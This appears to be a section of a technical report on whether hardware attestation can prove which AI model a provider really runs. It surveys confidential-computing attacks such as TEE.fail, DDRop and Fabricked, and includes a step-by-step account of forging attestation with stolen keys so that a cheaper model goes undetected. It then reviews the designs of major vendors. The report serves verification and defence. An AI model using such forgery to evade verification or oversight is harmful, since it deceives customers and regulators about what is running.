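| Manufacturer keys | Only genuine chips hold keys that the chip maker has certified | Anyone with a stolen key can sign a report naming any model |
| Processor and its firmware | They measure the image correctly and keep the host out of protected memory | The host can fake the measurements, or change the weights after the machine has hashed them |
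| TPM | Software can only extend its registers, and its key never leaves the chip | An attacker can sign register values that don't match what the machine loaded |
| Guest kernel | It enforces dm-verity and keeps programs apart | Altered weights reach the server although the report has the right root hash |
| Loader | It hashes the same bytes that it loads | The report names one model while another runs |
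| Inference software | It answers every request with the loaded weights | The right weights sit in memory while another model answers |
| Accelerator | It keeps the host out of its memory and describes itself truthfully | The host can change the GPU's copy of the weights |
| Build system | It adds nothing to the source code that people reviewed | The approved measurement belongs to a program with a hidden way to load other weights |
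| Verifier | It performs every check against the right reference values | It accepts a report that it should reject |

These layers don't back each other up, so a single failure can be enough to let a swapped model go undetected. If each of the nine had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

Faults are also harder to find in some layers than in others. Anyone with the loader's source code can check whether it misreports what it loads, and the attestation report shows whether a server is running that loader. But a customer can't open a working processor and confirm that it does only what its maker describes. A faulty processor can also hide faults in the software above it, because it signs the evidence about that software.

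### Physical servers and confidential virtual machines

On a physical server with a TPM, the customer must trust the firmware, boot loader, kernel and every privileged program, since any of them could change the weights in ordinary memory. She must also trust anyone who can open the case, because a separate TPM chip records only what reaches it through the motherboard's wiring. Somebody who tampers with that wiring may be able to send the chip the measurements of a clean boot while the processor runs something else.

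A confidential virtual machine is meant to remove the need to trust the host's firmware, hypervisor and operator, but the customer must still trust the guest kernel, loader and inference software. The customer also depends more heavily on one chip maker for memory encryption, access controls, security firmware and signing keys. A flaw in a generation of processors affects every provider that uses them, rather than just one manufacturer's machines, as a flaw in server firmware would.

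Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the cloud company responsible for guaranteeing that the signing key hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. This suits a model developer who rents servers from a large cloud company. It is less useful to a customer who suspects the cloud company of swapping the model, because that same company provides the guarantee.

### Flaws in the platform and flaws in the service

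Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks of confidential inference into two kinds. *Systemic* risks come from the components that everyone on the platform uses. *Introduced* risks come from how a particular team designs, builds or configures its service, and exist even if the platform is sound.

The systemic risks in their catalogue are:

- flaws in the processor's isolation, the hypervisor, or the software that requests attestation reports
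- flaws in the accelerator's own protections
- malicious changes to hardware or software at a supplier, before it reaches the data centre
- broken encryption or hash algorithms, and stolen attestation keys.

The introduced risks include starting a protected machine without checking that it is the right one, allowing debug mode, leaving the accelerator's protections off, and bugs in the inference program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also identify the small network clients inside the protected machine as a risk. The host carries all their traffic, so it can pose as the server and send data designed to exploit a bug in a client.

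The catalogue's main purpose is to protect the secrecy of weights and prompts, so some of it has little to do with substitution. For example, a thief who copies encrypted weights and waits for a way to decrypt them hasn't changed which model the server runs.

An operator can respond to systemic risks by watching for newly published vulnerabilities and installing fixes quickly. For models that need the highest security level in RAND's scheme, it should also employ experts to look for unknown vulnerabilities. For introduced risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend security reviews, simulated attacks and several layers of defence.

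Whether a flaw counts as introduced or inherited depends on whose system is being assessed. For example, dstack's own developers introduced the flaw of changeable container tags, but a company that builds its service on dstack inherits it with the platform.

The build system gets particular attention in the catalogue because everyone can review the source code and still run something else. If the provider alone compiles the loader, customers can't rule out an addition that loads another model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three remedies:

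1. Each party builds the program from source and compares its result with the published one. Every step has to be reproducible, including the compiler, the container and the final machine image.
2. If that isn't possible, experts compare the finished program with the source code, using tools made for analysing programs.
3. An independent organisation builds the program and publishes evidence that it matches the source.

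Rebuilding doesn't help if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, because they'll all get the same tampered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed that build tools for Intel's protected programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

The best-documented systemic failures of recent years concern memory. A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, and the processor encrypts what it sends there. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel's earlier design for PCs had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. To reach a terabyte on servers, designers gave up the ability to detect altered or outdated memory. They also chose *deterministic* encryption, in which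 writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes.

Two groups of researchers have since shown that somebody with access to a server can exploit the weaker protection cheaply. One group, based partly at KU Leuven in Belgium, presented *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025), then the Battering RAM attack, and most recently *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The other, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, developed WireTap and TEE.fail. The equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap costs between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025).

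| Attack | Access to the hardware | Cost of parts | Assumption that it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | One visit to a memory module | About $10 | Memory modules report their size truthfully |
| Battering RAM (2025) | The motherboard of a server with DDR4 memory | About $50 | A check during boot will expose misbehaving memory |
| WireTap (2025) | The memory connection of a DDR4 server | Up to $1,000 | Encrypted memory traffic gives nothing away |
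| TEE.fail (2025) | The memory connection of a server with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Tapping current servers takes an expensive laboratory |
| DDRop (2026) | A brief visit to a DDR5 server | $159 | Memory returns the latest data that the processor wrote |

The attacker normally needs control of the server's software as well, which a provider that owns the server already has.

BadRAM let a dishonest host fake AMD attestation reports and put backdoors in any virtual machine that AMD's technology protected, according to the researchers' statement in Tom's Hardware's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico*. A provider could have run its own loader and presented the approved loader's measurement. AMD responded with firmware updates that check for duplicated memory addresses. A new flag in the attestation report shows that the check ran and found none, according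 to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. A verifier can reject any machine whose report lacks the flag. De Meulemeester and Wilke list a similar check on Intel's server processors.

TechRadar reports that Battering RAM gets past both companies' checks because it can start misdirecting memory after boot. A compromised AMD server could therefore still show the flag. KU Leuven presents this as evidence that the earlier fixes left the underlying hardware exposed. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which appears to concern Battering RAM, AMD declines to release a fix because the attack falls outside its published threat model.

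WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, but this is a threat even when the model's weights are public, because the processor's attestation key is also in that memory. Both attacks recovered such keys from Intel machines, and a host that has one can forge attestation evidence. In TEE.fail, the key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer who insisted on the latest patches would still have accepted evidence signed with it.

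TEE.fail then showed that an attacker could sign false Intel reports on machines with no protection. The attacker could also present an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. Using both, the attack passed the checks of two applications built on dstack, including a front end for a language model, while the work ran unprotected.

A provider could use this to swap in a smaller model. When a customer sends a nonce, an unprotected server writes a report containing that nonce, the approved measurements, the approved model hash and a hash of the server's own connection key. It signs the report with the stolen key and attaches the borrowed GPU evidence. The report then passes the usual sequence of checks, including the one that links it to the connection, even though the server is answering with the smaller model.

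The result for AMD was narrower. Unmitigated Risk lists AMD attestation keys among what TEE.fail extracted, but the researchers' own summary describes extracting a signing key from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. Such a theft could still matter, because a thief with the key a service uses to sign its answers can sign answers from any model. Duddu and He's service keeps such a key in protected memory, though on Intel hardware.

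De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop on an Intel server to replace the recorded launch measurement of their own virtual machine with a legitimate one, which Intel's firmware then signed. The forgery works even in TDX's optional mode with stronger memory checks. In the default mode, they could also read another customer's virtual machine and switch it into debug mode (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

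An attacker who can forge the launch measurement can also fake the run-time registers, because the attacker then controls the software that extends them. That software can add the expected hashes for the kernel, the command line and the model in the right order, so putting the root hash in a register instead of the launch measurement doesn't protect it from this attack.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited, that no simple software patch is feasible, and that both companies consider the attack outside their threat models because it needs physical access. Both companies took the same position on TEE.fail, in Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

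AMD hasn't applied that rule to every physical attack. It fixed BadRAM, and in December 2025 it released updates for another attack that could run code on the processor's security chip, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too. AMD seems more willing to act when a firmware update can stop the attack.

### Attacks by a host that never opens the server

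Some recent attacks need only the software access that confidential computing assumes a hostile operator will have, so they count as failures even by the manufacturers' own definitions.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Fabricked in April 2026. AMD treats the host's firmware as untrusted, but that firmware still helped set up the processor's protections. A malicious version could leave them incomplete while the processor reported that everything was in order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time. It let the host read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports, so a malicious image passed as a trusted one.

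An unpatched flaw like this is more convenient than an interposer (a small board between the processor and its memory) for a provider that wants to swap models, because the provider could install the altered firmware on every server without buying or fitting any parts. The researchers also showed that a host could turn on debug mode after attestation, when the verifier has already checked the report's debug flag.

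AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for the flaw and says it affects some products based on Zen 5, AMD's recent processor design. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD also lists updates for the two previous designs.

StackWarp, a hardware flaw that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany published in January 2026, lets a host run its own code inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers used it to recover a private key and take control of the guest kernel. The launch measurement would still be correct, because the machine did start from the approved image. Code with that control could load other weights, or put the approved model's hash in the attestation report field that the caller fills in.

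AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity and released its main fixes in July and October 2025. For virtual machines whose integrity is especially important, the researchers also advise operators to turn off *hyperthreading*, which runs two tasks on one processor core at once. A verifier who worries about this attack would want evidence of both the microcode version and the hyperthreading setting.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* summarises another report to the company, describing how a hypervisor can make the security processor read outdated memory, so that recent changes inside the virtual machine are lost.

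Other attacks only observe, such as the one in *TDXRay* (2026), where software on an Intel host tracks which parts of memory a protected machine uses. These patterns can reveal private data, but the attack doesn't change the weights or forge a report. It would affect the model check only if the patterns exposed a signing key.

These flaws also weaken old evidence. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, about eight months before it became public. A customer who saved a valid AMD report during that period can't tell from the report alone whether a host had exploited the flaw. Requiring newer firmware protects her future checks but can't establish which model answered her earlier.

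### Failures of TPMs and signing systems

TPMs have also had flaws. In June 2025, the Trusted Computing Group reported an error in the reference code on which manufacturers base TPM 2.0 firmware. MiTAC Computing, a server manufacturer, explains that an ordinary program could trigger the error by sending malicious commands to the TPM. An attacker could then read data stored in the TPM or stop it from working. AMD judged that the TPM built into its processors' firmware was affected and issued a security bulletin.

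An attacker who obtained an attestation key this way could sign false register values, but the reported flaw doesn't necessarily reveal a whole key. A verifier should therefore set a minimum firmware version for the TPM as well as for the processor.

A failure in the signatures on low-level code can be worse, because that code runs before anything that could report on it. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check the signature on *microcode*, the code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. An attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP, and the processor could then no longer be relied on to measure a loader or protect the weights.

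In that case the signing key stayed secret, but the check was faulty. In 2023, by contrast, an extortion group broke into the computer maker MSI and published private keys that MSI used to sign firmware. They included keys for Intel Boot Guard, which a processor uses to check the first firmware it runs. Intel said that MSI had generated those keys and that they weren't Intel's own.

Anyone with a leaked firmware signing key can sign altered start-up firmware that the affected machines will accept. If that firmware is also the root of trust for measurement, it can record the approved hashes instead of the real ones for itself and everything after it, including a loader that misreports which model it loaded. On some machines, the processor measures the first firmware before running it, so the altered version leaves an entry that a verifier can reject. A leaked Boot Guard key is also hard to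 replace because the manufacturer permanently fixes the corresponding value in the hardware.

MSI mostly makes consumer machines, so the leak isn't evidence about AI servers in particular. But server manufacturers also sign firmware, and a customer can't tell from a valid signature whether the manufacturer still has sole control of the key.

### What if the provider holds the hardware?

A provider that swaps models to save money may own the servers. It can open the case whenever it likes, and its engineers already control the host software. Yet AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their technologies promise, and many designs built on them, such as PAL\*M by Chantasantitam and colleagues, do the same. **On current servers, an attestation report can't by itself prove the model's identity against a determined provider with physical access.**

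Chuang and colleagues describe this as a gap between how manufacturers design the technology and how people use it. Manufacturers expect a data-centre operator to keep attackers away from the machines, but many applications use the technology so that nobody has to trust the operator.

There are several possible replies.

Data-centre controls such as locked cages, cameras, access logs and a ban on working alone on a server make it harder for a rogue technician to fit an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three other routes of attack: contractors with access to the racks, tampering while parts are in transit, and government orders. Good controls reduce the risk from the first two. They do much less against the provider's management, which can authorise access to the servers and decide what goes in the log.

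**Independent custody.** A provider that sells a model's answers could rent its servers from another company, which would then control the building. The provider would need help from that company or one of its staff to carry out a physical attack. This is a real improvement for a small provider on a large cloud service, but a cloud company that sells its own models, or a developer with its own data centres, doesn't have this separation.

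The customer also needs evidence of who controls the chip. The auditors of WhatsApp's service found that a genuine signature doesn't provide this. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners identify their machines by the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are building similar checks, which verify a machine's location or accept only listed processors.

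A list of approved processors would reject a key stolen from any other chip, as long as the suspected provider doesn't compile the list. Someone also has to remove a processor from the list when it is sent for repair or resold, since a buyer could take as long as needed to extract its key.

Tamper-evident seals on a server's case can show that somebody opened it, if an independent inspector applies the seals and later checks them. Searching only for an interposer may not be enough, because a provider that has extracted an attestation key can remove the equipment before the inspector arrives and continue to forge reports.

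Interposers are also getting harder to detect remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes only minutes to install. SecurityWeek likewise says Battering RAM's device can sit unnoticed between the processor and its memory.

**Newer memory protection.** Processors could directly address the weaknesses behind these attacks by encrypting the same data differently each time and checking that memory is unaltered and current. De Meulemeester and Wilke call strong cryptography a principled countermeasure, but note that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned it for large server memories. They also suggest building memory into the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tap but limits a server's memory capacity and prevents upgrades.

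Neither helps machines already in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that RAND's top two security levels call for hardware that resists physical attacks. The memory attacks above suggest that current server processors don't meet that requirement on their own.

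The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make attacks by a machine's owner not worth the effort. Estimates used to put the equipment for tapping memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues tapped memory for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. The DDRop team has published its board designs and firmware, so other attackers don't have to repeat the research.

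A stolen key also spreads the attack's cost over many servers. If a provider saved $10 an hour per server by running a smaller model on 100 servers, it would save $1,000 an hour, enough to pay for TEE.fail's equipment in the first hour. Labour would add to the cost, but probably not enough to deter a large provider on financial grounds alone.

Customers could notice this kind of fraud more easily by comparing reports. Intel's certificates identify individual processors, so 100 servers that share one stolen key would appear to be the same machine. To avoid being noticed, the provider would have to attack more processors or hide the servers behind one address.

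The risk of exposure may be the greater deterrent. An engineer can change a model path in a configuration file and later call it a mistake. Fitting an interposer, extracting a key and writing software to forge reports are much harder to explain, and they require several people to keep quiet. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, but the provider would have to keep the attack secret for as long as it sold the service.

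Testing the model's outputs is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the server's hardware. A forged attestation report doesn't change how the model answers, so a provider that swaps a large model for a small one could pass attestation and still fail a statistical audit. Subtle swaps would often escape both checks.

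## Which services and devices attest their weights?

Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have each built AI services on attested hardware, and all four measure the software that handles users' requests. Meta states that its attestation also covers the model's weights. It is unclear from the other three companies' announcements and technical briefs whether theirs does.

All four companies designed these services mainly to keep users' data private, which helps explain the gap. If the measured software stops prompts from leaving the machine, the prompts stay private whichever weights it loads, so a company can keep its privacy promise without proving which model answered.

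One exception is a weight file that can run code. When Apple announced its service, Trail of Bits pointed in *PCC* (2024) to its own Sleepy Pickle attack, which swaps a model's weights as they load.

The table compares what the companies have published. A company that doesn't mention its weights may still measure them, but the label "confidential computing" is not evidence that it does.

| Service | Measures the software? | Covers the weights? | Who can check the reference values? | Ties the user's connection to the report? |
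|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes | Unclear from Apple's announcements | Researchers, using a public log and published software | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute | Yes | Google's brief doesn't say | Google; outsiders can see hashes of the application programs | Indirectly, through a key that only attested servers can use |
| Meta Private Processing | Yes | Yes | Eligible researchers for the software, but only Meta for the models | Yes, for the first machine, which then checks the model's machine |
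| Azure confidential inferencing (preview) | Yes | Microsoft doesn't say | Users and auditors, through a ledger | Indirectly, through a key that only attested machines receive |

### Meta's logged models

Private Processing runs language models on WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise unread ones. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, a model gets into an attestation report like this:

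1. Meta sends the model's hash to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare signs the hash to prove that it has logged it.
2. A protected machine checks the model against this proof before loading it.
3. The machine puts the proof in an *attestation bundle*, together with proofs for its other software and a nonce from whoever is connecting.
4. It generates a new connection key. The AMD processor then signs a report containing a hash of the key and a hash of the bundle.

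The model's hash reaches the report through the caller-supplied field, so the honest-loader condition applies.

The user's phone verifies an *orchestrator*, the protected machine that receives requests, and the orchestrator verifies the servers that run the model. The phone doesn't connect to those servers, so the user depends on the orchestrator's code to check them, as with Tinfoil's router.

This arrangement should stop an intruder from loading a model that Meta never logged, but it does less to stop Meta from choosing a cheaper model. A model passes if its hash is in the right section of the log with a valid signature, hasn't expired and isn't on the revocation list. Models stay valid for months because Meta updates them irregularly. If Meta logged a large model in March and a small one in April, a server could load either in May and still pass.

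A server could keep running a model for up to about a day after Meta withdraws it. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, but each list's signature is valid for 24 hours, so the server could keep presenting an old list until its signature expires.

Outsiders can't judge the models because Meta keeps them and the system prompts private, though it releases its programs to eligible researchers. An outsider can only see that Meta has logged a new model and ask why. The log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

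Two of the 28 findings in Trail of Bits' audit concerned these private items. The items' hashes didn't preserve the file structure, and the check against the log could fail silently. The auditors rated both as low severity. But a hash that ignores file structure may be the same for two differently arranged sets of files, and a failed check only protects users if it stops the model from loading.

The auditors also gave a high severity rating to the finding that the machines running the language models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. In its current white paper, Meta describes a virtual machine that shuts down if this check fails.

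Trail of Bits also found that a malicious insider at Meta could bypass the measurements by setting `LD_PRELOAD`, an environment variable that makes Linux load extra code into a program as it starts. The attestation would still have been valid. The auditors gave the example of code that secretly copied users' messages, but injected code could presumably have replaced the model too. Meta now limits the characters that environment variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables.

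### Apple's public software releases

*Private Cloud Compute* introduced Apple's service for requests that need larger models than a phone or laptop can run. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with approved measurements can read it. According to the part of Apple's announcement reposted on ComputerBase, a German technology site, those measurements must match a software release in a public log, and the attestation includes all the code on the server.

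A promise about code doesn't settle whether the attestation covers weights, because weights are data. According to a contents list from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, Apple's updated security guide has a chapter on "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour after it boots. The list doesn't show whether these assets include weights or whether the attestation report includes the assets' hashes.

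Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each software release and run it on a Mac. The tools run inference with demonstration models, so researchers learn little from them about the model in production.

*OpenPcc* (2026) calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so it could in principle build a chip that signs false measurements.

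Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, where this objection is weaker. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the fleet's hardware, which should make it harder to pass off a compromised processor from elsewhere as part of the fleet.

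Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It promises to publish every binary for the new servers but doesn't mention the weights. It also says the protections will arrive gradually over a summer preview.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's statements about its controls over the system that provisions these servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the year to April 2026. Such an audit gives evidence about a company's procedures over a period, but users can't use it to check which model answered a particular request.

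### Google's internal gatekeeper

Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on users' phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the phone and the first server as attesting to each other. A more detailed outside security review describes the phone as relying on Google to judge the hardware evidence.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes how Google checks a server before decrypting data for it. The phone's software contains a fixed public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. The servers behind the first one rely on Borg Prime's tokens in the same way.

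Borg Prime is therefore the verifier, and the reference values are internal to Google. The company publishes hashes of the application programs in a ledger before it uses the programs. It plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but had not done so when it published the brief. It doesn't list model weights among the things it measures or publishes.

Anderson and colleagues' firm, NCC Group, spent 100 person-days on the work, which did not cover the AMD-based platform. They conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that user data could leak only if Google as an organisation decided to allow it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified server.

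A lone engineer at Google might struggle to run an unapproved program, but if Google itself switched to a smaller Gemini model, users would have no independent evidence of the change.

### Microsoft's attested containers

Azure's confidential inferencing is closer to an ordinary cloud service, in which customers send requests to a model that the cloud company hosts. Microsoft announced it in 2024, and *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still lists it as a preview, with OpenAI's speech-transcription model Whisper.

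Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes two measurements that could cover a model. The virtual machine extends a PCR in its virtual TPM with the dm-verity root hash of its system disk. It extends another measurement with a policy that lists the containers it may run and their commands, environment variables and attached storage.

A container's hash covers any weights stored inside it, but weights that the container fetches from elsewhere are covered only if it checks them. Microsoft doesn't say whether Whisper's weights are stored in one of those containers or fetched. Tinfoil names the weights and puts their root hash in its measured configuration.

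Customers encrypt their requests with a public key from Microsoft's key management service. The service gives the private key only to machines whose measurements satisfy its policy, and it sends customers evidence about the key and the policy. Any approved machine can then answer the request. Customers learn that the machine met the policy, but they can tell which model it ran only if the policy allows just one model.

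Microsoft can update the service at any time, as long as it first records the change in a ledger that outsiders can audit. It aims to let auditors see source code, but some OpenAI models use proprietary inference programs. For those, Microsoft may have to show that the program can't leak data by relying on restrictions around it, such as limits on network and disk access. These restrictions would be useful evidence about privacy, but the program could still answer prompts with the wrong model.

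### Records of what an agent did

AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or making payments, raise the same problem. Sokolov discusses an *action evidence package*, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. The agent's own software writes the record, so if the operator has swapped the model, the record can be complete and correctly signed but still name the wrong model.

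Sokolov compares this record to an aircraft crew's logbook, and hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder. His proposal links the two by putting a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce into a TPM quote, which also includes a register holding the model's measurement.

The verifier then gives separate verdicts on the action and the machine. Suppose an agent issues a refund that a manager properly approved, but the register contains the hash of an unapproved model. The verifier marks the action *authorised* and the machine *contested*. An auditor who read only the agent's record would miss the unapproved model.

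To reproduce the agent's decision, an auditor would need the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator as well as the quote, and even then the result might differ on another machine.

All of this depends on measuring the model, which Sokolov calls "an engineering commitment not all deployments make today". His experiment used a stand-in hash, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to measure a real model.

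### Signed and encrypted models on devices

Some models run on phones or on *embedded devices*, computers built into products such as cameras and industrial machines. The person who wants to swap or copy the model may have the device in their hands. Developers can protect the file in two main ways:

- **Signing.** The device checks the developer's signature before loading the model, and needs a minimum version number to prevent rollback.
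- **Encryption.** The device stores a decryption key in protected hardware and unlocks the model when it needs it. This makes the weights harder to copy.

Neither method by itself lets a distant party check which model the device loaded.

Thistle, which sells security software for embedded devices, offers an example of encryption. Its design uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal side and a secure side with its own small operating system. The model is loaded in four steps:

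1. A loader on the normal side passes the encrypted file to a program on the secure side.
2. That program decrypts the file with a key that stays in secure storage.
3. The decrypted model goes into an area of memory that a Linux kernel module guards.
4. The module lets the inference program read the model only if the program has a valid signature.

The inference program can read this memory as if it were an ordinary file, so the program needs few changes. But the decrypted weights end up on the normal side, where the kernel has to protect them. Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check unless the device also uses secure boot, dm-verity, signed kernel modules and strict limits on memory access.

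The signature in step 4 identifies the program that reads the model, not the model. The design also uses AES in counter mode, which on its own doesn't detect flipped bits. An attacker who knew the original weights could work out the secret stream of bits and use it to encrypt a different model of the same size, without learning the key. dm-verity would detect the substitution if the encrypted file were on a disk that it protects.

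Meta has a model that runs on users' phones and looks for scams in WhatsApp messages. Meta says it records every version, including experimental ones, in a public ledger before deployment so that it can't send a special model to one person. It also publishes the weights so that researchers can test what the model does, which they can't do with the private models in Meta's cloud service.

Laptops have more of the hardware needed for attestation. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs have a separate AI chip called an NPU (neural processing unit). According to metbcy's personal technical note *NPU attestation*, these machines can give good evidence about the NPU, its firmware and its driver, and can sometimes provide a hash of the model file, but rarely one of the weights in the NPU's memory. To fix this, metbcy suggests having the NPU's firmware hash the weights as they arrive and extend a PCR with the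 result.

### Adding evidence to a hospital scanner

This kind of evidence is harder to add to machines already in use. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 proposal from the certificate company DigiCert, gives the example of an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. The regulator wants to know that the hospital is using the version it cleared. The model's vendor wants to stop the hospital from copying the weights, and the hospital wants to keep its patients' scans from the vendor.

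Ideally, a hospital scanner would give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an attestation report whose model hash matches that of the version the agency cleared. But the scanner may have been installed years ago and may not have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to sign the report. Adding one could be difficult because the FDA cleared the scanner as a fixed configuration and the hospital may be unable to take it out of service.

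Trzupek proposes recording the scanner's PCR values once, while it is in a known good state, and using them as reference values. The vendor would hash, sign and encrypt the model, and the scanner would receive the decryption key only after passing attestation.

Under this plan, the recorded values would include any implant that was already there. Trzupek also wants to leave the cleared software untouched, but something has to fetch the key and decrypt the model before the diagnostic program can read it. That would probably mean adding software to the scanner, even if the diagnostic program itself stayed the same.

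Scanners without a TPM could use a software imitation of one or an identity certificate installed at manufacture. Trzupek says the certificate method proves only the state of a file. Such evidence doesn't meet the honest-loader condition, because no hardware attests to the program that computed the hash.

If an ordinary company's server fails attestation, the operator can withdraw the key and shut down the model, but doing that to an MRI scanner during a procedure could put the patient at risk. Trzupek therefore recommends enforcing the check when the scanner boots or requests a key, repeating it between procedures, and defining a safe reduced mode for when the check fails. With this approach, a model that changed during a scan might keep running until the scan ended.

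DigiCert demonstrated its service with a working deployment that wrote a receipt to Sigstore's public log. However, the output shows a new confidential virtual machine with Intel's run-time registers, which Trzupek calls the easy case. Trzupek also says that attestation controls the release of the model's key, not the model. The output records that the machine received the key, but it doesn't include a hash of the model.

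The proposal also calls for a standard format for the reference values of weights and adapters, similar to the formats that exist for firmware. Without one, the vendor, the device maker and the verifier have to agree on their own method for hashing a model. If one party hashes the original files and another hashes a converted copy, their values will differ even when the scanner is running the cleared weights.
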